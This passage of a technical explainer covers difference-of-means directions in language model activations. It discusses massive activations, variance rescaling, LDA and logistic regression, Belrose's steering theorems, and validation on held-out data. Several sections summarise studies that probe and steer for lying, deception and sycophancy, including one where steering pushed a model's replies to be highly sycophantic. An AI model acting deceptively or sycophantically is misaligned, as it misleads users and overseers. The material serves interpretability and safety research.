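In a dot product, coordinates with large values count for more. This matters because coordinates in many language models have very different ranges. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports single entries thousands of times larger than the typical entry. (These "massive activations" are individual numbers within a vector, whereas an activation here is the whole vector.) The paper's working definition is an entry above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median.

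In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, but in models such as Mistral-7B they also occur at some commas and at words like "and" and "of".

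These values depend very little on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, the models performed as well as before, but setting them to zero ruined the models' predictions. The values act as constants that the models need, and since they are nearly the same in both groups, they almost entirely cancel in δ.

Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels most of a very large activation, but the small remainder can still dominate δ. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while more typical entries have standard deviations of around 0.5. With 250 examples per group, chance alone would typically make the two class means differ by about 13 in that coordinate. If the behaviour changed each of the other 4,095 coordinates by 0.1, their combined contribution to δ would have a length of only 6.4. The direction would then point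 mostly along a coordinate unrelated to the behaviour.

How serious this is depends on which tokens are used. A full stop is a convenient place to read the activations for a statement, but in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop in the text has massive values. Averaging over all tokens is also risky if the first token is included. An entry of 2,557 at the first token adds about 26 to an average over 100 tokens but 13 to an average over 200, so a difference in text length between the groups becomes a large component of δ. Leaving out the first token prevents this in LLaMA2-13B, but is less effective in models with massive values at commas and common words.

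Adding a fourth coordinate to the worked example shows the effect on the scores. Its values are 990 and 1,000 for the two negatives, 1,010 and 1,000 for the two positives, and 1,010 for the new point. The class means now differ by 10 in that coordinate, so δ = (3, 4, 0, 10), and the fourth coordinate accounts for 80% of its squared length. The new point's κ rises from 0.04 to 1.61, so a 1% change in one coordinate has moved the point from near the midpoint to well beyond the positive mean.

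Switching to cosine similarity doesn't help. All five cosines in the enlarged example are between 0.89 and 0.90, because every activation now points almost entirely along the fourth coordinate. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes the same effect in earlier language models, where a few coordinates with large averages and high variance dominated cosine similarity. To correct this, the paper proposes subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

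Massive values seem to occur in more than a few older models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a small number of early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. These blocks strongly amplify any token whose vector lines up with a particular direction. Since later layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the large values persist through the middle layers, where researchers usually read activations.

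*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to remove the need for massive values by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the models produced the same kind of outlier inside the new channel. Sun and colleagues did train models without massive values by adding explicit constants to the attention mechanism, so they are avoidable in principle.

### Dividing each coordinate by its variance

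Martorell and Bianchi give the clearest recent example of this problem in a set of directions. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They built the directions much as in the persona-vector recipe, from answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions under opposed system prompts, such as one for a sad tone and one for a happy tone. But they also divided each coordinate of the difference of means by its variance within the two groups.

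Martorell and Bianchi then compared this version with the plain difference of means on 40 held-out texts, layer by layer. The plain version's separation collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers for the Gemma 3 models, which have a large share of their variance in one coordinate, and for the interest direction in Qwen 2.5 7B. After the division, all 32 directions separated the held-out texts the right way round at their selected layers. The gaps ranged from 1.54 to 6.29 pooled standard deviations, though these figures are optimistic because they also used the held-out texts to choose the layers.

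A reversal can't occur on the training examples, because their positive mean always scores exactly ‖δ‖ above their negative mean. It can occur on held-out texts, which here were quite different from the training texts. The happy and sad training texts were answers to questions such as what photosynthesis is, while the held-out texts included statements such as "I feel light and excited about today." The likely explanation is that the dominant coordinate differed between the happy and sad answers for some reason unrelated to mood, and that this difference vanished or changed sign in the held-out texts.

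The rescaled direction w has entries wᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of coordinate i within each group, averaged over the two groups. Scoring the original activations with w is the same as standardising every coordinate and then using a plain difference of means. We divide by the variance rather than the standard deviation because standardising divides both δᵢ and the new activation's xᵢ by σᵢ, so each term of their dot product is divided by σᵢ².

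In the enlarged example, the average within-group variances are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 25, so w = (3, 8, 0, 0.4). The fourth coordinate's share of the squared length falls from 80% to about 0.2%. Because w no longer runs from one class mean to the other, κ needs the more general formula κ = 2(x − m)·w/(δ·w), which still puts the class means at −1 and +1. The new point again has κ = 0.02.

Rescaling also changes the relative weight of coordinates that didn't need correcting. In the first two coordinates, the ratio changes from 3:4 to 3:8, which turns the direction by about 16 degrees. The new direction gives more weight to coordinates that are consistent within each group than to coordinates that only differ a lot between the groups. This makes it a better read-out, since the scores no longer depend on each coordinate's units. But it is no longer the displacement between the class means, so steering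 along it pushes activations somewhat away from the line joining the means.

Martorell and Bianchi steered with the rescaled directions, which still had an effect. A separate language model compared pairs of replies steered in opposite directions. It picked the intended reply as happier, more focused and so on in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the steered model and the state.

Dividing by the variances can overcorrect. Variances estimated from about 20 examples are noisy, and a coordinate with a variance near zero gets a very large weight. If the second coordinate in the example had a variance of 0.01, its entry in w would be 400, and it would dominate the score as much as the fourth coordinate did before. Adding a small constant to every variance limits this. The division treats each coordinate separately, whereas the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹δ, also corrects for how coordinates vary together.

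### When a few examples dominate

A few unusual examples can distort the direction too. Suppose nine contrast pairs have difference vectors of length 1 that all point the same way, and a tenth has one of length 10 at right angles to them. The average is 0.9 units along the first direction and 1 unit along the second, so the tenth pair has more influence than the other nine combined. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging reduces the tenth pair's contribution to 0.1 units.

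*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that this fix made steering Gemma 3 27B more effective for 12 of 20 concepts, and that none of the others lost more than a point. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for a concept labelled "golden_gate_centric", where a few examples had difference vectors about ten times as long as the rest. Gains tended to be larger for concepts whose difference vectors varied more in length (correlation 0.65). The pattern didn't hold for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, whose difference vectors varied less in length, so it's worth checking the lengths before applying the fix.

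Scaling the differences also makes each positive example's influence depend on which negative example it is paired with. The resulting direction is no longer μ+ − μ−, so κ again needs the general formula, with the new direction as w.

### Angle and length

An activation has a length and an angle, and the centred score depends on both. If the behaviour affects only the angle, differences in length add noise to the scores. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle–Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained one linear probe on the original activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone.

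In every model and dataset, the probe on scaled activations was about as accurate as the one on the originals, while the probe on lengths was close to chance. This is unsurprising because each block in these transformers normalises the residual stream before computing with it, which removes most of the information in its length.

The match between the first two probes is less informative for some models than for others. In the Llama and Qwen models, lengths varied fairly little in the middle and later layers, so removing them could have changed little. Gemma-2-9B was a stricter test because its lengths varied far more in most layers, and the probes still matched. But Gemma-2-9B is only one model, and Aparin and Gaintseva caution that more complex behaviours may have a different geometry. Their evidence doesn't directly cover lying or role-play.

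Scaling every activation to length 1 before computing anything can create a difference between the groups in a coordinate where their averages were equal. In the original three-coordinate example, the positive examples are longer than the negative ones, so scaling shrinks their third coordinate more. The new point has a large third entry, so the resulting difference changes its κ from 0.04 to −2.7. Which score is better depends on whether the model uses that entry, which can't be determined from the arithmetic. Scaling also fails at tokens with massive values, because one or two coordinates account for almost all of the length.

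An activation's length matters for steering, even if it carries little information about the property. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a direction and compared keeping their original length with increasing it by 20%. The increase reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the targeted property stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

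## Choosing between difference of means and other linear directions

The main alternatives to δ are the directions found by linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and by logistic regression, which fits a classifier to the individual examples. Either method can separate two groups much better than a difference of means. Researchers still use δ mainly because the direction that best separates two groups is usually not the direction in which their means differ.

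### What each method optimises

All three methods produce a vector w and score an activation x by the dot product w·x. The gap between the two groups' mean scores is then w·δ.

Projecting onto a vector w of length 1 separates the two means by w·δ, where δ is the difference between them. This gap is largest when w points along δ, which is the difference-of-means direction. That direction does not depend on how widely the examples scatter around their means.

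LDA takes into account the variance of the scores within a group, which is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance. It maximises (w·δ)²/(wᵀΣw), the square of d′, which is the gap between the mean scores in standard deviations. The solution is w = Σ⁻¹δ, so no linear direction has a higher d′ on the examples used to compute it. The LDA direction is the same as δ if δ lies along a principal axis of the variation within groups, which is always true when activations vary equally and independently in all dimensions.

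Logistic regression has no such formula. It turns each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+b)), and an algorithm adjusts w and the constant b to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each example is −log(probability given to the correct label). Confident mistakes produce large losses. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 produces a loss of 4.6, while giving it 0.99 produces a loss of 0.01.

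Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and LDA find the same direction if both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. But a typical study has only a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, some weight vector w almost always separates the groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression then has no best solution, because making w longer always reduces the loss. As w grows, it turns towards the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the widest empty band between the groups. That direction depends only on the few examples at the edges of the band.

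Researchers usually stop this growth by adding a penalty on the length of w. A very strong penalty brings the direction back to δ, provided the penalty doesn't apply to b. So "the logistic-regression direction" can mean anything from the maximum-margin direction to the difference of means, depending on how strong the penalty is.

### An example with correlated noise

Suppose a behaviour moves activations by 1 unit along the first coordinate and has no effect on the second, so δ = (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Along δ, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so d′ = 1. For Gaussian groups this gives an AUROC of 0.76, and the two histograms overlap heavily.

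The LDA direction Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9). The gap along this vector is still 1, because the means don't differ in the second coordinate. But the variance of the scores is 1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so their standard deviation is 0.44. This gives a d′ of about 2.3 and an AUROC of about 0.95.

The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so it is useless by itself, but it helps estimate how much of the first coordinate is noise. If the negative mean is at (0, 0) and the positive mean is at (1, 0), the activation (1.4, 1.5) has a first coordinate beyond the positive mean, so its score along δ places it firmly in the positive group. But a second coordinate of 1.5 typically comes with noise of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 in the first. Subtracting this from 1.4 leaves 0.05, which is close to the negative mean's first coordinate of 0. Dividing each coordinate by its variance would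 change nothing here, since both variances are 1.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a difference of means as capturing "whatever linear signal best separates the two conditions". The example shows that this isn't true in general. The paper measures detection with a separate logistic-regression probe, so the error doesn't affect its detection scores. Overlapping histograms along δ therefore don't show that the model lacks the information. A quick check is to fit LDA or logistic regression to the same activations and compare AUROCs on held-out data. If the other method does much better, the activations contain the information and δ is a poor way to read it.

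In this example, the cosine similarity between δ and the LDA direction is 0.74, but the directions can differ far more in real models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the hierarchy among instructions, compared difference of means, LDA and logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. All three separated the groups cleanly, but the absolute cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.02 between δ and the LDA direction, 0.07 between δ and the logistic-regression direction, and 0.30 between the LDA and logistic-regression directions. Random directions in a space of this size would have an average absolute cosine similarity not much below 0.02.

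### Estimating the covariance

LDA's main practical difficulty is estimating Σ. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to determine from a few hundred examples. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, because the examples within each group don't vary along some directions. If δ has any component along those directions, projecting onto that component gives every training example in a group the same score. This separates the training groups perfectly but is only weak evidence that new examples will separate too.

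Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the standard remedy, which is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to LDA, and a very large λ gives δ. In the correlated example, λ = 1 changes the direction from (1, −0.9) to (1, −0.45) and lowers d′ from 2.3 to 1.6. This partial correction still recovers much of the separation lost by using δ.

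A value of λ is only meaningful relative to the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting λ = 1 would almost eliminate the correction for a typical dimension in Llama but barely change it in Gemma, so they express λ as a multiple of the average variance.

### Encoding and decoding

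In the example, the LDA direction has an entry of −0.9 for the second coordinate, even though the behaviour doesn't affect that coordinate. A negative entry therefore doesn't imply that the behaviour lowers the coordinate. Nor does the size of an entry show how strongly the behaviour affects the coordinate, since it depends on the units. If we measure the second coordinate in units twice as large, its values halve and its entry becomes −1.8, the largest in magnitude.

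Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned neuroscientists against assuming that a classifier's large weights show where a signal originates. A classifier trained on brain recordings can put large weights on places that have nothing to do with the signal, because activity there helps to cancel noise elsewhere. Those weights could mislead a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue.

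An encoding model describes how the measurements change when a property is present, while a decoding model describes how to estimate the property from the measurements. Multiplying a linear decoder's weights by the covariance of the data converts them into the corresponding encoding pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion before interpreting which brain regions contributed to a decision.

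For LDA, the conversion gives δ. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points along (1, 0). Using the covariance of all the data together, as Haufe and colleagues do, changes the result's length but not its direction. So δ is the change in the average activation between labels, while projecting onto Σ⁻¹δ is the best way to read the label from an activation.

Researchers should use the difference of means, δ, to find out which features of the model's activity accompany lying, and a decoder to find out whether lying is detectable, though neither method removes confounds.

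### What Belrose's theorems guarantee

In a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Nora Belrose proved three theorems that help explain why adding δ to a model's activations works well. Suppose the model classifies statements as true or false using a linear predictor, β·x + α, whose weights β we don't know. We have only labelled examples, and the labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different property from the one the model uses. The theorems assume that the predictor is at least somewhat related to our labels, in the sense that its average loss on them is lower than that of the best constant guess.

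The first theorem is that every such predictor has a positive dot product with δ. Suppose β·δ were zero or negative. The predictor's average output would then be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. For a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average output. Replacing both groups' average outputs with the overall average would raise the output for positives and lower it for negatives, or leave both unchanged, so it couldn't increase the loss. Every example would then have the same output, which amounts to a constant guess, so the original predictor couldn't have beaten one.

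The second theorem is the converse. Any β whose dot product with δ is positive can beat a constant, given a suitable scale and α. This is a weak requirement. In the two-coordinate example, (1, −0.9), (1, 2) and even (0.01, 5) satisfy it.

The third theorem concerns steering. Moving an activation one unit along a unit vector u changes the predictor's output by u·β, so the best direction would be β if we knew it. Since we don't, Belrose looks for the u with the best worst case over all predictors that beat a constant, which is δ/‖δ‖. If u had any component at right angles to δ, some eligible predictor would have a large enough weight opposite that component to make its output move the wrong way.

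Suppose the model's predictor is the LDA direction, (1, −0.9). Moving one unit along that direction raises the predictor's output by 1.35, while moving one unit along δ raises it by only 1. But if the predictor is (1, 2), moving one unit along the LDA direction lowers the output by 0.6, while the same move along δ still raises it by 1. Moving along δ therefore has less effect in the first case, but it raises the output in both.

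The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change. For a predictor like (0.01, 5), a unit step along δ raises the output by 0.01, which might not affect the model's behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the model reads the property linearly, and it doesn't account for side effects of the edit.

The guarantee also applies to confounds. If the labels correlate with an instruction to lie as well as with lying itself, a predictor for the instruction also beats a constant predictor, so adding δ raises its output too. Successful steering with δ is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the property it is named after.

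### When the class means are equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) studies how to remove a property from activations so that no linear predictor can recover it. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, but if the means differ, some linear predictor does better.

So although scoring along δ can discard much of the available information, all of the linear information depends on δ. In the correlated example, deleting the first coordinate removes the difference between the means. The AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.5 because the second coordinate has the same distribution in both groups.

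A nonlinear rule may still work when the means are equal. Suppose a layer has one coordinate that is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and another that is +1 if the model asserts the statement and −1 if it denies it. Honest replies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and lies are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four points are equally common, both class means are (0, 0) and δ is zero, but multiplying the two coordinates gives +1 for every honest reply and −1 for every lie. If a later layer computes this product and stores it along its own direction, δ computed there will separate the groups. A zero difference at one layer is not evidence that the model can't distinguish lies from honest replies.

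*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9 because a random positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time. The theorem still holds because it concerns average loss, and the few positives at −9 add a large loss to any predictor that relies on this ranking.

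With two groups of equal size, subtracting half of δ from every positive activation and adding half of δ to every negative one makes the means equal. A later post from EleutherAI shows that this is the smallest change that removes all linear information about the property, if the labels are available. According to the post, the edit can also make the property easier to recover with nonlinear methods, because the shift depends on the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the property better than networks trained on the original data.

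### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared these kinds of direction on the disputed question of whether language models represent truth. Earlier probes that seemed to detect truth had failed even on simple statements containing the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

They wrote most of their statements from fixed templates that place cities in countries, translate Spanish words, or compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. For the false city statements, they drew the wrong countries with the same frequencies as the right ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also negated statements with "not", joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three sets of more varied statements from earlier work.

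To choose which activations to use, they gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the answer. The first, at the city's name, probably identified the city. The second, at the end of the prompt, already encoded the answer. The third was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. They used the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself.

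Plotting these activations showed that true and false statements didn't always separate in the same direction across different sets of statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in roughly the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both sets separated in the same direction. In some layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false city statements was at right angles to the direction for their negations.

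Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature such as close association could explain this. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. If t is the effect of truth on activations and a is the effect of association, the difference of means is roughly t + a for the plain statements and t − a for the negated ones. Computing one direction from equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels a and leaves t.

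They tested this by training probes on statements together with their opposites. Adding negated statements to the city set improved accuracy on other sets, though mainly on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" set also improved accuracy on sets with very different wording, which is better evidence that the opposites cancelled something other than truth.

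The probable-text control mentioned earlier used 10,000 texts that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on these texts fail when truth and probability conflict. The conflict is strongest for negated Spanish translations, where the correlation between the two is −0.89. The probes' failure is good evidence that the models represent something about truth beyond how probable a text is.

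Logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search (CCS) had similar accuracy on the 13B and 70B models, but difference of means did worse on the 7B model. CCS finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without being told which is true. For difference of means, Marks and Tegmark used plain δ when the training and test statements came from different sets, but used the version with the covariance correction, which is LDA, when they came from the same set.

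#### The normalised indirect effect

To test whether the model uses a direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it two worked examples and then a Spanish-vocabulary statement to label as TRUE or FALSE. They measured PD, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and averaged it over the true statements (PD⁺), the false statements (PD⁻), and the false statements after adding the direction (PD*). The normalised indirect effect is

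NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

If PD is normally −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and adding the direction raises PD for the false statements to 0.1, the NIE is 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. As before, 0 means no effect, 1 means a complete switch, and a value above 1 means an overshoot. In the reverse experiment, they subtracted the direction from true statements and measured how far PD fell, as a share of the same gap.

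Each cell below gives the NIE for logistic regression, then for the difference of means.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
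| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Probable text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

Leaving out the probable-text control, the difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, including those with CCS, though one of those 14 was as close as 1.03 against 1.02. The advantage is large in the 13B model. In the 70B model, it is modest for making false statements seem true, and there is no clear advantage for making true statements seem false, where both exceptions occur.

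More accurate probes didn't always have a larger causal effect. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13B model the NIE of the difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The way they scaled the directions may account for part of the difference. They set the length of each added vector so that adding it to the average false statement produced the same probe score as the average true statement. For the difference of means, this vector is δ. For any other direction, the length is ‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between that direction and δ, so the vector is always shorter. With a cosine of 0.07, as in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the logistic regression vector would be only 7% as long as the difference-of-means vector.

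Their results also come from one family of models and from simple, uncontroversial statements, which can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

### A benchmark with 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many more methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers in each. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples for each. Half of the examples were responses in which GPT-4o mini had included the concept, and half were ordinary responses without it. The test set included harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

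For steering, another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a very low rating on any of them makes the overall score low. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, and tested the best one on instructions they hadn't used to choose it. This compares the directions more fairly than the scaling in Marks and Tegmark's comparison, which didn't search for the best length for each direction.

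| Direction | How it is computed | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | μ+ − μ− | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Logistic regression on tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LAT | Main axis of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A matching feature learned without concept labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
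| PCA | Axis of greatest variance among positives | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means and the probe did about equally well at detection (the gap isn't statistically significant), but the difference of means was clearly better at steering. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark. PCA and LAT do badly at detection because they find whatever varies most, which may not be the concept. Using the labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder's feature raised its detection score to 0.917 but didn't improve its steering.

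A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection, which makes the other detection scores less impressive. Many of these concepts are subjects that a text mentions by name, so detecting them is weak evidence that a method can detect behaviours such as lying, which have no vocabulary of their own. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, which is a useful baseline for judging the steering scores.

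### Steering at equal cost to the model

A direction might steer better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by measuring how much each edit changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared steering effects at the same level of disturbance, for values of λ from near LDA to δ. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

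In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for detection was. So δ's advantage for steering doesn't come only from stronger pushes. For sentiment, however, a direction between LDA and δ had an effect 27–56% stronger than δ's, although this gain shrank or vanished when the texts used for steering matched those used for detection.

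### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested the simple rule that logistic regression is for detection and the difference of means is for steering. They used Llama 3.1 8B and studied deception, awareness that a situation has serious consequences, and sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim. They read the last token, averaged the scores of all relevant tokens, or trained an attention probe, a form of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token.

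The AUROCs below are for test data that differ from the training data in topic or format.

| Behaviour | δ, all tokens | Logistic, all tokens | δ, last token | Logistic, last token | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.696 | 0.571 | 0.685 |
| High stakes | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.861 |

Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression detects deception and high stakes best, while the difference of means detects sycophancy best. The table suggests that which method does better depends more on the choice of tokens than on the behaviour. With all tokens, logistic regression does better for all three behaviours. With the last token, the difference of means does better for deception and sycophancy and equally well for high stakes. Sycophancy looks different mainly because its replies follow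 a template and differ only near the end ("I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany"), so the last token is the best place to detect it. Some of the gaps, including the one between the two best deception probes, are within the margin of error.

The deception figures combine two different tests. In the first, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer, and only the preceding scenario makes it a lie, much as in the training data. δ over all tokens reached 0.992 on this test. In the second, the model plays a character who either lies or tells the truth, and the honest and deceptive answers use different words. The best of the five probes reached only 0.706 on this test. The choice between δ and logistic regression matters little compared with that drop.

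Bajwa and Poesio measured steering with a version of the NIE in which the model judges whether a transcript shows the behaviour. The difference of means had the largest effect for deception and high stakes. In the high-stakes test on unfamiliar conversations, its NIE was 1.34 at twice the normal strength, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. But these comparisons favour the difference of means, because they used the same kind of scaling as Marks and Tegmark's and because Bajwa and Poesio used the difference of means to choose the layers.

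In the same test, steering changed how the model judged a transcript far more than how it behaved in its own replies. Another language model rated how strongly those replies treated the situation as high-stakes, and the average rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10, while the coherence of the text fell from 6.2 to 3.9.

For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction had the most consistent effect on the model's judgments. Adding the difference of means at normal strength made the model less likely to call an unfamiliar transcript sycophantic (an NIE of −0.92) but raised the sycophancy of its own replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. This direction came from averaging over whole replies, which dilutes any difference that appears only at the end. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token version, their best sycophancy detector, so it is unclear whether the difference of means is a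 poor way to steer sycophancy or whether they averaged over the wrong tokens.

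## Checking that a separation holds on new data

The examples used to compute δ always look separated along it, because the positive class's mean projection is exactly ‖δ‖ higher than the negative class's. With a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, the two histograms may not overlap at all, even if the labels are random. Showing a real difference therefore requires held-out data and comparisons with what the same procedure produces when no difference exists.

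### Why the training examples look separated

Suppose each group is n random draws from the same distribution, with covariance Σ, so the labels are arbitrary. The two group means still differ by chance, and we can calculate the resulting d′ on the training examples.

1. The chance difference δ has covariance 2Σ/n, so its squared length averages 2 tr(Σ)/n. The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.
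2. The gap between the groups' mean scores is ‖δ‖, so the squared gap is also about 2 tr(Σ)/n.
3. The variance of the scores within a group is δᵀΣδ/‖δ‖². Since δ is itself a random vector with covariance 2Σ/n, this is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ).
4. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives d′² ≈ 2D/n, where D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²).

So d′ is about √(2D/n) on the training examples. D is the effective dimension, which equals the number of coordinates if they all vary equally and independently, and is smaller otherwise. With n = 100, d′ is about 9 if D = 4,096, which is more than enough to separate the histograms completely, and 1 if D = 50. On held-out data d′ averages 0 in both cases, because the new examples are independent of the chance errors in δ.

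The inflation arises because each training example is part of its own class mean. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, an example's dot product with itself averages 4,096. The example has a weight of 1/100 in its class mean, which adds about 41 to its dot product with δ. Dividing by the length of δ, about 9.05, gives a shift of 4.5 units towards the example's own side. Examples in the other group shift 4.5 units the other way, which accounts for the entire gap.

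*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with two samples of 50 points drawn from the same 1,000-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The samples separated very well when projected onto a direction from a classifier similar to a support vector machine. For a difference of means, the formula gives a d′ of 6.3 on such data.

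### When there is a real difference

Suppose the true means are 3 standard deviations apart, with D = 4,096 and n = 100 as before. The squared length of δ is about 9 from the real shift plus 82 from noise, so the d′ on the training examples is √91, or about 9.5. That is barely more than the 9 we get with no shift, so we can't tell from the training histograms which case we are in.

Only the part of δ that lies along the true shift helps separate the categories on held-out data. The cosine similarity between δ and the true shift is about 0.31, so the held-out d′ is 0.31 × 3, or about 0.9. More examples reduce the noise in δ, so d′ approaches 3 from above on the data used to compute δ and from below on held-out data.

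| Examples per group | Training d′, no shift | Training d′, real shift of 3 | Held-out d′, real shift of 3 | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| 1,600 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 6,400 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.98 |

A property can be present even when the held-out result is poor. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008) proved that noise in the class means can make this kind of classifier no better than chance, even when the right direction would classify perfectly. For example, with 10 examples per group and a true shift of 5 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated direction δ would classify about 67% of new examples correctly, compared with 99% for the true direction.

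The table assumes that activations vary equally in every dimension. Real activations don't, so D is smaller than the number of coordinates, but it is hard to estimate. With 200 training examples, the obvious estimate can't exceed 198, and it would be about 190 if the true value were 4,096. A small D also doesn't guarantee that δ tracks the behaviour. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 141 and the other 4,095 have 0.5, roughly as in the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, D is about 1.1. The training scores are then barely inflated, but δ still points mostly along a coordinate that may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

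### How few positive examples are enough

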